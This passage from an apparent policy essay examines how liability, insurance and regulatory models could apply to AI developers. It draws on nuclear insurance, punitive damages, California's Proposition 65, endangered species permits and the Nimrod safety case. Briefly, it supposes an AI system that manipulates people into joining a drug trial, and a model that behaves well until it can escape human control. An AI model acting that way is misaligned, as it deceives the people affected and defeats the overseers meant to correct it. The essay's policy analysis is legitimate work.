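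The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After executives at one company ignored warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and the chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

This is impressive, but the nuclear industry was also under constant threat of action by a powerful regulator, as Trout acknowledges. AI developers have no comparable regulator. An engineer who inspects a reactor also knows what a safe pump or valve looks like, but an inspector at an AI developer would have to judge models that their own makers do not fully understand. Trout expects insurers to make up for the lack of past claims by modelling how a disaster could happen. They may be able to do this for a stolen model or a cyberattack, but it would be much harder for a model that evades human control.

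### Insurers' response to AI

Insurers have so far shown more interest in avoiding large AI risks than in regulating them. In late 2025 several big American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators to approve policy wording that excludes claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In 2025 some Lloyd's of London insurers began to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools, but these policies were for ordinary business losses, such as losses caused by a chatbot giving a customer the wrong answer.

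This suggests that a legislature can't require $100bn of AI insurance and assume that somebody will sell it. If nobody did, the requirement would amount to a ban. But it doesn't show that a compulsory scheme would fail, since nuclear insurers also needed a cap and a pool before they could offer enough cover.

Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent. Ramakrishnan cites a forthcoming article by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which draws on cybersecurity to argue, much as he does, that liability cannot be the main protection against dangerous AI. A cyber insurer that insists on expensive security may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Cyber insurers also struggle to learn from past attacks. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers for hacked companies often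 discourage written reports on what went wrong, because customers might use them in court.

An AI insurance pool would remove the first difficulty but not the second. A developer that fears creating evidence for claimants has the same reason to withhold its test results from an insurer, unless the law both requires it to share them and limits their use in court. That limit would make it harder for injured people to prove their claims.

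### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would deal with uninsurable disasters by charging developers for the risk before a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. A company could afford to compensate them, but a system that deceives people to reach its goals could do far more damage elsewhere.

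The amount depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $1tn and there are 100 near misses for each one, charging $10bn per near miss would cover the expected cost, and a developer with $20bn could pay. If there were only ten, each charge would have to be $100bn, which would bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that punitive damages can cover harms 1,000 times the greatest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

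This clever answer to the judgment-proof problem would work best for dangers that appear often, such as criminals repeatedly using a model for minor cyberattacks, and worst for the danger Weil considers most serious. He notes that a model that understood its situation might behave well until it could escape human control. Such a model would produce few or no near misses. He suggests that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do drugs.

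His calculation also assumes that insurance can help pay punitive damages. California, where many of the OpenAI suits are, does not let insurers cover them, so a developer there could pay them only from its own assets. A legislature could change that rule, and probably should if it adopted his proposal.

Proving the size of the risk would be difficult too. If jurors thought that one in 100 such incidents would become a $1tn catastrophe, the charge would be $10bn; at one in 10,000, it would be $100m. Experts could sincerely disagree by that much, and Weil concedes that researchers still need to develop ways of estimating these risks.

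American law on punitive damages is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve them for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, whereas Weil would base them on the risk the developer created, even if it had followed the best available practice. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that the Constitution seldom permits punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the drug trial did $5m of harm, that would usually keep the punitive award below $50m, a tiny fraction of $10bn. The Court has let juries consider harm that nearly happened, but it does not let them punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, who would include most victims of a hypothetical catastrophe. A legislature might have to impose a public fine instead.

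### Taking more risk to survive

A very large claim can also make a developer more dangerous after the harm has happened. Ramakrishnan points out that lawsuits take a long time, and that a company expecting a ruinous judgment may spend that time taking big risks in the hope of surviving.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $20bn in assets and expects to owe $50bn. If it behaves cautiously, its shareholders will be left with nothing. It could instead rush out a new model that has a 10% chance of earning $60bn and a 90% chance of doing another $30bn of harm. On average this costs society $21bn. If the gamble succeeds, the shareholders keep $30bn after the developer pays the judgment, and if it fails they lose nothing more, so the gamble is worth $3bn to them on average.

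Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying in AI, where companies are already racing to build more capable systems. A possible government rescue would not remove the temptation to take reckless risks before the trial, because executives would still expect to lose much of their money and standing if the company failed. A negligence rule would reduce the danger somewhat, because the company would have a better chance of winning the case and taking such risks could turn the jury against it.

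Insurance would also help if it covered the whole claim, because the shareholders would still have something to lose. Otherwise, someone would have to stop the firm from releasing a risky new model. Aguirre's scheme would let a judge do that by injunction, but only if the judge learned about the model before its release.

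## California's Proposition 65: a harsh default that produced warnings on everything

Aguirre's scheme depends on developers wanting the safe harbor enough to show their systems are safe. California has applied a similar rule to toxic chemicals since 1988. Under Proposition 65, a business must warn people before exposing them to a chemical on a state list, unless it can prove the exposure is too small to matter. Karkkainen treats the law as the model of a penalty default that brings out information.

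Proposition 65 helped California set safety standards unusually fast and prompted manufacturers to remove lead and other poisons from many products. But it also led companies to put warnings on products that nobody had shown to be dangerous, because a warning cost less than proving that none was needed.

### How the law works

Voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986 by about two to one. The state now lists more than 950 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, according to Polsky and Schwarzman in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (2020). They favour the law, and Polsky used to litigate cases under it for the state.

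Proposition 65 doesn't require a business to warn about a carcinogen if lifetime exposure at the level in question would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. For chemicals that cause reproductive harm, the business is exempt only if a dose 1,000 times larger would have no observable effect.

The business has to prove that it qualifies for an exemption, and *Health and Safety Code section 25249.10*, as published by Public.Law, requires its evidence to be as scientifically sound as the evidence that put the chemical on the list. In a 2001 case that Karkkainen cites, claimants sued dentists for not warning patients about the mercury in their fillings. The claimants had no evidence that the mercury was harmful at that dose, but the court held that the dentists had to prove it was not. One judge who disagreed with this reading of the law called the settlements it would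 produce "judicial extortion", according to a legal commentary co-written by Rebecca Ceniceros. The judge thought most defendants would settle even baseless claims to avoid paying for the scientific evidence.

The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost $912,500. The attorney general argues that every exposure without a warning can count as a separate violation. On that reading, a company that failed to warn 10,000 customers could in theory owe $25m. Anyone may sue after giving 60 days' notice if no public prosecutor is already pursuing the case. A private enforcer who wins keeps 25% of the penalty and can recover lawyers' fees.

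The state can make the exemption easier to use by publishing a safe harbor number, a daily dose below which a company does not have to warn (0.5 micrograms for lead). A company that relies on this number still has to measure how much of the chemical its customers take in, but it no longer has to argue about how much is dangerous.

### Quick standards and cleaner products

Proposition 65 gave companies a reason to want numerical standards quickly, because the duty to warn applied whether or not the state had published any.

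David Roe, an environmental lawyer and the law's principal author, reports in *Toxic Chemical Control Policy* (2002) that the state set 282 numbers in less than five years, and that no company had challenged any of them in court. One section of the federal Clean Air Act, which raised almost the same scientific questions, had produced seven standards in 20 years. California spent about $5m a year on the work, while the EPA spent about $81m a year on assessing chemical risks. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* (Krimsky, 2017) describes how, during the first 40 years of the federal Toxic Substances Control Act, regulators restricted few of the many chemicals they had identified as potential threats.

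Roe also mentions that most of the science behind California's numbers came from the EPA's files. Much of the law's early success seems to have come from removing companies' reason to obstruct a regulator that already had the data, rather than from making them reveal what they knew, as the usual account holds. An AI regulator would have no such files to start from.

The state also seems to have published safe harbor numbers more slowly over time. By 2020 it had published more than 300, not many more than in 1994, and most listed chemicals still had none.

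The law's effect on products is easier to see. Polsky and Schwarzman list cases in which manufacturers reduced or removed lead in brass faucets, hair dye and calcium supplements; arsenic in wooden playground equipment; and toxic solvents in nail polish. They also found that companies used the state's list to get suppliers to disclose what was in their materials, which suppliers are often reluctant to do.

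Companies sometimes reformulated because a competitor had. Roe said in a talk described by Stanford Law School that once one brand had removed a chemical, no rival wanted to be the only one on the shelf with a cancer warning. Because manufacturers seldom make a separate version for California, people in other states benefited too.

Roe's strongest evidence concerns air pollution. Between 1988 and 1997, reported emissions of the listed chemicals fell by about 85% in California and about 50% in the rest of the country. California has strict pollution laws and might have done better anyway, so Roe also looked at chemicals that Proposition 65 did not cover. Emissions of those fell by about the same amount in California as elsewhere. The companies reported these figures themselves, and Roe was not a neutral judge of his own law, but the difference is difficult to explain without Proposition 65.

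### When a warning is the cheapest way out

Roe meant companies to clean up so that they wouldn't have to warn anyone, and he regards every warning as a failure, but many companies chose to warn. The Los Angeles Times' *You see the warnings everywhere. But does Prop. 65 really protect you?* (2020) describes one of them, Vermont Soap, which makes natural products. In 2015 the state listed beta-myrcene, a compound in lemongrass and hops, after studies linked it to kidney tumours in rats force-fed large amounts for up to two years. The company's founder doubted that washing with lemongrass soap was dangerous, but he couldn't afford to test everything or fight in court, so he added a warning. He lost at least one customer as a result, who returned $7,000 worth of goods.

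Proving a product safe would have cost much more. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimated in *California Court of Appeal Upholds Lead Safe Harbor Under Proposition 65* (2018) that establishing a safe level of lead for a product costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies can ask the state to rule that a particular use is safe, but the Los Angeles Times found that the state had granted only nine such rulings in 32 years.

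In a hypothetical example, a company sells a soap that contains a listed chemical at a harmless dose. Proving that the dose is harmless would cost $200,000, replacing the chemical would cost $50,000, and doing nothing would carry a 50% chance of paying $120,000 to settle a lawsuit. A cancer warning would cost the company sales if no other soap had one, but customers would have no reason to avoid its soap if every soap had one.

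| Choice | Cost if no competitor warns | Cost if every competitor warns |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the dose is safe | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Replace the chemical | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Do nothing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Print a warning | $150,000 | $5,000 |

The company replaces the chemical if no competitor warns, and prints a warning if they all do. It never pays for proof that exposure is safe. Doubling the cost of a lawsuit would not change either decision, because proof would still cost more than a label.

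The example also suggests why the law cleaned up some products but led to warnings on others. When few companies warn, each has a strong reason not to be the first. Once warnings are common, adding one does a company almost no harm, so they spread further.

Warnings become less informative as more safe products carry them. Suppose one product in ten is dangerous, and 95% of dangerous products carry a warning. If only 5% of safe products carry one, a product with a warning has a 68% chance of being dangerous. If 90% of safe products carry one, the chance is 10.5%, barely above the 10% rate for all products.

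Polsky and Schwarzman reply that warnings appear on only a small fraction of what shops sell, and that they were always aimed mainly at businesses. They quote a former public enforcer who says people ignore a general sign on an office building but pay attention to a warning about lead in children's jewellery. This is a good defence of specific warnings in markets where few products carry one, but a weak one of the signs at parking garages and hotels.

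Warnings protected factories from lawsuits less reliably than they protected the makers of consumer products. The state had approved standard wording for product labels, so a company could copy it and be fairly safe from lawsuits. But a factory had to decide who was breathing its emissions and how to reach them. Karkkainen describes successful lawsuits over newspaper warnings and mass mailings that had reached too few people or the wrong neighbourhoods. He thinks this uncertainty, rather than the warnings themselves, pushed factories to reduce their emissions. If so, the law worked better where a company could not be sure that a warning would protect it.

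### Who received the settlement money

Private lawsuits made the threat believable without a large state budget, but they also created a business in settlements. According to the National Law Review, about 40 private enforcers filed 5,398 notices of alleged violations in 2024, an average of roughly 135 each.

The Los Angeles Times used the attorney general's records to count 829 settlements in 2018, worth $35m. It found that lawyers' fees made up nearly three-quarters of the more than $300m that businesses had paid since 2000. CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues* (2025) uses the same records to report more than 890 settlements worth over $26m in 2022, and more than 1,300 settlements in 2024.

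Some of these settlements changed very little. In one, a salsa company paid $100,000 to settle a claim over lead and changed the serving size on its label from a tablespoon to a teaspoon, which cut the lead per serving by two-thirds without changing the salsa.

Another dispute began in 2016, when a private enforcer accused more than three dozen tea companies of exposing customers to lead. Nineteen of them, led by Starbucks, went to court and then agreed on a limit with the enforcer. The attorney general objected that, according to the enforcer's own tests, 15 of the 19 had never sold tea above that limit. A judge approved the agreement anyway. The enforcer's law firm received $480,000, or 82% of the money, while the enforcer received $26,250 and the state $78,750.

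Tea drinkers learned almost nothing from the case. None of the companies put a warning on its packages, and by law only the attorney general's office could see the test results. The penalty default had led somebody to test the tea, but the settlement let the companies end the case without telling the public the results.

The enforcer's lawyer said his work had helped public prosecutors reach larger settlements, including one that removed lead from soft drink bottles. Settlement totals also leave out companies that cleaned up their products before anyone sued. The lawyers' share therefore doesn't show whether the law was worth its cost, only that enforcers could earn a living from cases that made nobody safer.

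A bill in the California Legislature, *AB 2577* (2026), would require a judge to find that a settlement benefits the public before approving it. It would also create a procedure for deciding lawyers' fees when the attorney general objects to them.

### Better labels and the acrylamide cases

California has tried to make the warnings more useful. For decades, companies typically warned only that a product contained chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Under rules that took effect in August 2018, they had to name a chemical in the standard warning and direct people to a website with more information. But they could use a short version that left the name out, and many did.

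In December 2024, the state revised the short version of the warning so that it too must name a chemical, according to Bureau Veritas' *Enforcement Trends*. Companies have until 2028 to switch. The law firm Hunton warns in its *CA Prop 65 Brochure* that the changes give private enforcers new grounds to sue. The new label also requires a company to find out which chemical it is warning about, which the vague label let it avoid.

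The warnings have also faced constitutional challenges. Acrylamide forms in some foods during frying and roasting, and causes cancer in laboratory animals. The attorney general's early cases led to limits on it in French fries. A later attempt by enforcers to require cancer warnings on coffee was widely ridiculed, and the state exempted coffee in 2019. In 2025 a federal court ruled that acrylamide warnings on food were unconstitutional because they forced companies to repeat a disputed scientific claim. The court barred the attorney general and private enforcers from requiring them, and the state appealed that June, as National Law Review reports. In June 2026 the attorney general agreed to a judgment in favour of a cosmetics trade group that had challenged warnings about another chemical, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026).

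Experts disagree far more about the dangers of AI than about those of acrylamide, so a law that made developers publish warnings about AI's dangers might face the same objection. Liability alone would avoid it, because it wouldn't require developers to say anything.

### Whether people were less exposed

The best direct evidence on exposure comes from *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, in which Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues used a national survey of chemicals in people's blood and urine. After California listed a chemical, its level in people's bodies usually fell, both in the state and nationwide, according to The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025). Californians also had lower levels than other Americans on average.

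This fits the claim that manufacturers changed their products nationwide, but it also fits other explanations, such as federal rules or growing public concern about the same chemicals. Because the decline happened everywhere, there is no unaffected group for comparison. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* discloses that part of the study's funding came from payments that litigants in Proposition 65 cases had directed to the institute instead of paying civil penalties.

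*De-Sludging California's Prop 65*, a critique published by the Cato Institute, found no evidence that cancer rates had fallen in California compared with states without such a law. This isn't strong evidence that the law failed, because cancers can take decades to develop, and a comparison between states would miss much of the benefit if the law made products safer in every state.

None of this research separates the effect of people reading warnings from the effect of manufacturers trying to avoid printing them. The emissions data and the reformulated products suggest that most of the benefit came from manufacturers.

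### The cheapest way out for an AI developer

A penalty default produces useful information only if providing that information is the cheapest way to escape the default. Proposition 65 came closest to meeting this condition when companies needed the state to set an exposure threshold, and fell furthest short when they could copy a warning label instead.

The AI equivalent of a Proposition 65 label would be a blanket disclaimer. If a law lifted strict liability from any developer that disclosed its model's dangers, every developer could publish a page saying that its model might give wrong medical advice, help criminals write malicious code or act against instructions. These warnings are true of every frontier model, so readers couldn't use them to tell which models were more dangerous. The disclaimer would also do nothing for most victims of a catastrophe. Someone buying soap can read the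 label, but a patient in a hospital that loses power after a cyberattack has never seen the developer's terms of use.

Aguirre's scheme would not accept a disclaimer, so the easiest way to satisfy it would more likely be a standard risk report. Once a reviewer had approved one, other developers would have good reason to copy its tests, headings and wording. Polsky and Schwarzman quote a defence firm advising clients that anyone who departs from the approved label is likely to face a challenge. Similarly, a developer that ran an unusual test and reported an ambiguous result could lose an exemption that a competitor received after running only the standard tests.

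Standardized requirements can be useful. The limit for lead is useful because a company has to measure something and may get a result it doesn't want. A reviewer of an AI safety report could ask whether the developer could have filed the same report if the model had been dangerous. A developer could describe its safety policies in either case. Better evidence would be the results of an experiment that a dangerous model would probably fail, run on the model the company plans to sell. Some of the safety reports that AI companies already publish contain such results.

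A legislature could give disclaimers no legal effect and reject reports that lack such results. But if developers still couldn't afford proof, they would have to accept the liability or withdraw their products, including useful ones. Vermont Soap's label gave customers very little information, but it allowed the company to keep selling a soap that probably harmed nobody.

Fishing lure makers found a cheaper way to provide proof. After enforcers accused several of them of exposing anglers to phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, the industry hired a toxicologist. He calculated a safe concentration from how often people fish, how many times they touch a lure and how much of the chemical reaches their mouths. Seven companies settled on that basis for $90,000, and others could join for between $2,150 and $59,150, depending on their size. AI developers could similarly share the cost of designing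 tests. Each would still have to run the tests on its own models, and somebody other than the developers would have to decide what counted as a pass.

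## Endangered species permits: a ban softened through its exemptions

The US Endangered Species Act is harder to escape than Proposition 65, which companies could avoid by printing a label. A landowner whose project would harm a protected animal needs a permit, and must submit a plan for limiting the harm and making up for it. Hardly anyone applied in the first ten years. In 1994 the government promised not to ask permit holders for more if a plan proved inadequate, and within a few years there were more than 200 permits. The promise also made bad plans hard to correct. Some forest owners in North Carolina avoided the law by cutting down their trees before any protected birds moved in.

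### The ban and the permit

Section 9 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, which includes killing, harming or harassing it. Regulators and courts later extended the ban to destroying an animal's habitat, and the Supreme Court upheld that reading in 1995. Violators could face fines of up to $50,000 and a year in prison, and private citizens can sue to stop them.

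Since 1982, landowners have been able to apply for an incidental take permit. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Habitat Conservation Plans and "No Surprises" Assurances* says the permit allows harm that is a side effect of an otherwise lawful activity, such as logging or building houses. The applicant must first write a habitat conservation plan, which estimates the harm and sets out how to reduce and compensate for it, often by protecting habitat elsewhere. Karkkainen treats the ban as a penalty default and the plan as the way to escape it.

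The Fish and Wildlife Service approved only 14 habitat conservation plans from 1983 to 1992, but the total reached 225 by September 1997, according to a scientific review led by the ecologist Peter Kareiva. The review appears in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' hearing record, *Habitat Conservation Plans* (2000). The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1999) counted 246 plans by July 1999.

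According to CP&DR, a planning newsletter, landowners hesitated at first mainly because each plan had to include a clause letting federal agencies change its terms whenever they thought it necessary. A landowner could spend years negotiating a plan, give up part of the land, and then face a demand for more.

In many places landowners could also ignore the ban without much risk, since prosecutors had brought very few reported cases over land use. That began to change in some regions in the late 1980s. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), describes a Florida development company that killed two red-cockaded woodpeckers and cut down and buried 200 of their nesting trees. Its two top officials had to pay fines totalling $400,000.

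The threat was also believable around Austin, Texas, where the golden-cheeked warbler became protected in 1990. Hundreds of landowners paid for surveys of their land. An official letter confirming that a parcel had no suitable habitat could raise its value by as much as 25%, which suggests that buyers took the ban seriously. According to *The Scientific Foundations of Habitat Conservation Plans* (Harding, Crone and colleagues, 2001), 94 permits covered the warbler by September 1997. That was about two in five of all permits nationwide.

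The government's 1994 promise came a few years after these threats, and the Fish and Wildlife Service had started to simplify its procedures in 1992, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the promise was probably not enough by itself, because it applied in every state and the 208 plans that Kareiva's team collected came from only 13.

### The "No Surprises" promise

Under the "No Surprises" policy of August 1994, the government would not change an approved permit in a way that raised the landowner's costs or further restricted the use of the land's resources, even if changed circumstances left the plan unable to protect the species.

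The promise mattered because it could decide whether a landowner applied for a permit at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that a landowner would lose $800,000 by leaving a site undeveloped. The conservation plan needed for a permit would cost $300,000, with a 30% chance of failing and needing another $2m of repairs. If the government can make the landowner pay for those repairs, the permit has an expected cost of $900,000, so the landowner does not apply. Under "No Surprises" the permit costs $300,000 and the landowner applies, but if the plan fails, the species suffers unless somebody else pays for the repairs.

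As a compromise, the landowner could agree in advance to pay up to $500,000 for repairs. The expected cost would then be $450,000, still low enough to make the permit worthwhile, and some money would be available to correct a failing plan.

The best argument for the promise is that many species need landowners' help. The biologist Stuart Pimm told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that between half and two-thirds of endangered species are not found on federal land. At least 60% need somebody to manage their habitat, for instance by controlling weeds or setting periodic fires. The ban on harm can't make a landowner do any of this. A plan can, and by 1999 plans covered more than 6 million acres. (Not all of that land was better off, since the permits also allowed landowners to destroy habitat.)

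The argument against it is that biologists would learn more about a species during a plan, and some plans were very long. One timber company's plan in Washington state was to last 100 years. Kareiva's team also found that 81% of the 208 plans involved only irreversible effects, such as building on habitat. Reopening one of these plans would not restore the habitat, but the government could at least require the landowner to protect more land elsewhere.

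Courts can still strike down a permit. *HCPs Are Legal Requirements, Not Voluntary "Deals"*, a critical account of the programme, reports that a federal judge in Alabama declared several plans for the habitat of an endangered beach mouse illegal. In 2015 a court in California held that a timber company's 50-year permits covering northern spotted owls and salmon were arbitrary, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Habitat Conservation Plans under the Endangered Species Act*. But these cases concern whether the agency had good enough reasons to issue the permit. A plan that looked reasonable when it was approved but failed ten years later would be much harder to challenge.

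### The science behind the plans

The government had given up most of its power to correct plans later, so the plans needed to be right when it approved them. For Kareiva's review, carried out in 1997 and 1998, 119 researchers from eight universities, most of them graduate students, tested how much science the plans contained. They collected basic facts about 208 plans and studied 43 in depth. For each of the 43, they worked through 176 questions about the plan and 789 about each species they examined in it, comparing the plan with the research available when it was written.

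Only 22 of the 43 plans had a clear programme for monitoring the species, and just seven of those explained how the results would show whether the plan was working. The reviewers also checked whether plans estimated the harm to each species in numbers and adequately assessed its effect on that species. Of the 97 cases they examined, each pairing a plan with a species it covered, only 23 met both tests. Many plans relied on unproven measures to make up for the harm, and often let the harm begin before anyone had tested those measures.

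Harding and colleagues, who analysed the same 43 plans, found that 60% used all the available information that the reviewers considered essential. But much of the information the plans needed did not exist. For 42% of the species, there was too little data and analysis to tell how the expected harm might affect the population. Kareiva told senators in *About the Study* that nobody could have done better with such limited information, but that many of the plans "really should not be called 'science based'".

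The reviewers chose the 43 plans to cover a wide range of places, sizes and dates, so the percentages may not hold for plans in general. They also applied a stricter standard than the law, which requires only the best available data. They relied partly on their own judgment of what was adequate. But the Fish and Wildlife Service checked their data, and the reviewers made 99% of the corrections it asked for. The agency did not endorse their conclusions.

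The results show a weakness in the penalty default. It encouraged landowners to gather existing data but gave them little reason to pay for new research, because the law accepted the best data available. Agency staff were also poorly placed to demand new research. Kareiva told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that overworked staff often had to complete plans under enormous time pressure.

Monitoring could have filled some of the gaps. "No Surprises" may have made landowners more willing to monitor, since bad results could not lead to new demands. For the same reason, though, they had little to gain from finding out that a plan had failed.

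The government later tried to fix this. The *HCP Handbook*, its guide for people who write and review plans, says that every plan must include monitoring and reporting, citing a policy from June 2000. It also has a section on adaptive management, which means adjusting a plan as results come in. For example, a plan might require the landowner to protect another 50 acres if the number of nesting pairs falls below 20. This fits with "No Surprises", because the landowner knows before signing what the plan might require. In Kareiva's sample, the few plans with such provisions were more likely to have clear monitoring.

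It is unclear whether the plans have helped the species. Kareiva's team did not assess this because most plans were too new. Harl, Madden and colleagues reviewed three decades of plans on behalf of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife. So many required documents were missing that they could not properly measure the programme's overall effect or judge whether the monitoring required of landowners was adequate.

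### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The ban applies to land where a protected species lives. If the species doesn't live on similar land next door, the owner can legally make that land unsuitable for it. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, measured how often forest owners in North Carolina did this to keep out the red-cockaded woodpecker.

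The woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and feeds in pines at least 30 years old. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and the timber lost on a typical 200 acres was worth between $30,000 and $200,000. An owner could avoid this requirement by cutting the pines before they were old enough for woodpeckers to use.

Lueck and Michael used a government survey of 1,199 plots of privately owned pine forest, which recorded what was growing on each plot in 1984 and whether the owner had cut it by 1990. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot. Because the birds can travel up to 15 miles, an owner with many colonies nearby had more reason to worry that they would settle on the land. Lueck and Michael also allowed for the age, type and value of the trees and the quality of the site, which affect when owners cut.

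| Age of the pines | Chance of cutting with no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of cutting with 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

Most owners therefore behaved as they would have without the woodpeckers, but where there were many colonies, the chance of cutting trees at any given age was six or seven percentage points higher. Owners near the birds also cut their trees two or three years earlier on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes. Ben Cone, for example, was barred from cutting timber on about 1,500 of his 7,200 acres because of 12 woodpecker colonies. He began clear-cutting parts of the rest, and cut his trees at 40 years instead of 80.

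They estimate that early cutting destroyed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies in six years. For comparison, private land in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, had 84 colonies in the early 1980s. The law also stopped owners from cutting trees where woodpeckers already lived, and the study can't show whether the law saved more habitat than it destroyed. The evidence is weaker when the count includes only colonies within five miles, perhaps because the law already prevented cutting on some plots near colonies.

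Other studies found similar behaviour. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang, 2004) found that landowners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber and to clear-cut it. *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (Byl, 2015) estimated that owners were 25% more likely to harvest mature pines if woodpeckers were nearby.

The government responded with a programme called Safe Harbor, which began in North Carolina in 1995. An owner agrees to maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land. If more arrive, the owner may later remove their habitat after giving officials 60 days' notice so they can try to move the birds. This makes old trees less of a liability. In their draft follow-up, Lueck and Michael found little sign of early cutting between 1993 and 1997. However, enforcement had also become more flexible in that period, and their data for those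 years were less detailed. Byl found that a safe harbor programme had only a modest effect.

Owners will join such a programme only while they fear the ban. In April 2025 the federal government proposed to rescind the definition of "harm" that covers habitat. An expert quoted by News From The States warned that this could make the woodpecker agreements ineffective, because owners who were free to cut down the trees would not need the protection the agreements give them.

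### Who can reopen an AI safety case

AI developers would have good reason to want a "No Surprises" promise of their own. A developer might spend $150m on a safety case and then lose the exemption a month after release because a reviewer changed its mind. But a promise that lasted for the life of a product would be riskier for AI than for land. A forest changes slowly, whereas a developer may retrain a model several times a year, give it new tools or let it work for longer without supervision. A safety case for the original model may provide little evidence that the updated one is safe.

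An approval should therefore cover only the version and uses that the reviewer examined. Developers left to decide which updates need a new review would be tempted to call most of them minor, but requiring approval for every update would delay urgent security fixes. A better rule would list in advance the changes that need a new review, such as new training or permission to use new tools, and let developers make emergency repairs immediately, with review afterwards.

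A safety case can also fail when the model has not changed. Criminals may find a way around the model's safeguards, or a customer may connect it to software that nobody tested. The regulator should then be able to suspend the exemption, but only for harm that happens after the suspension. A developer that had hidden nothing would keep its protection for the earlier period, so it would know that a new discovery could not make it strictly liable for years of past use.

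Developers could also plan more easily if the safety case listed the consequences of a bad result. For instance, a developer could agree to disconnect its model from the internet if testers got past its safeguards in more than 1% of attempts. As with the nesting pairs, both sides would know the consequences beforehand. Someone independent would have to run the tests.

Aguirre's scheme keeps negligence liability after approval, so a developer that learned of a danger and did nothing could still owe damages. But a court would usually consider the developer's inaction only after somebody had been hurt.

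Reopening a safety case is most useful when the developer can still change or withdraw the system. A developer can restrict a model within hours if it runs only on the developer's own computers. Once the weights have been released, suspending the exemption affects who pays for later harm but does not remove any copies. Approving such a release, like permitting construction on a habitat, is hard to reverse, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence beforehand.

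### Staying just below the line

The timber study suggests that some developers would change their systems to avoid a liability threshold, which isn't always bad. Cutting down old pines destroyed what the law was meant to protect, but a developer that makes a model less autonomous to escape Aguirre's rule may have made it safer, as he intends.

Other changes would keep a system below the threshold without making it much safer. A developer could make its model stop for human approval every ten minutes, then give customers a button that approves everything in advance. It could also divide a general system into several narrow models and let another company sell the program that coordinates them. Each model might qualify for an exemption even though customers would use them together as one powerful system. A reviewer would have to test the combination customers were likely to use, including parts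 made by other companies.

A threshold based on dangerous abilities would create a different problem. If a developer became strictly liable once its tests showed that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, it could avoid that liability by not running the tests. A rule modelled on Safe Harbor would let it report the ability without becoming strictly liable just for having found it, perhaps for a limited period while it added safeguards. But victims would have weaker claims during that period, even though the developer already knew about the danger.

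AI developers might also hurry to release systems before a rule took effect. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, estimated that landowners on mapped habitat developed their land about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Lueck and Michael describe a more extreme case from 1999, when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year. An AI law that exempted models already on the market would give AI developers a similar reason to rush, and they would probably cut back on safety testing to save time.

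Lueck and Michael could detect early cutting because surveyors had visited the same plots before and after, and biologists had recorded where the woodpeckers lived. Researchers would need comparable records to tell whether AI developers were avoiding a threshold. Starting at least a year before the stricter liability took effect, a legislature could require developers to report how much computation they used, which tools their models could operate and how long the models could run unsupervised. If many new models later appeared just below the threshold, researchers could compare them with the earlier ones and check whether they were any less dangerous.

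## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that hid the danger

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, listed the hazard that later destroyed one of the planes. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's makers, had never properly assessed the hazard. The Ministry of Defence had rated it tolerable, and an independent adviser had approved BAE's work without reading the company's reports.

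In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), published by the UK government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented it. Nobody involved stood to gain an exemption from liability, so the Nimrod shows that a safety case can go badly wrong even without that incentive.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the risk of a fuel fire in this compartment is acceptably low". The argument gives reasons to believe the claim, and evidence supports each reason. The argument depends on assumptions too, which may be harder to spot. *CAP 760* (2010), a guide from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, lists assembling the claims, arguments and evidence as the last of seven steps. By then engineers should have identified the hazards and estimated how likely and how serious each one is.

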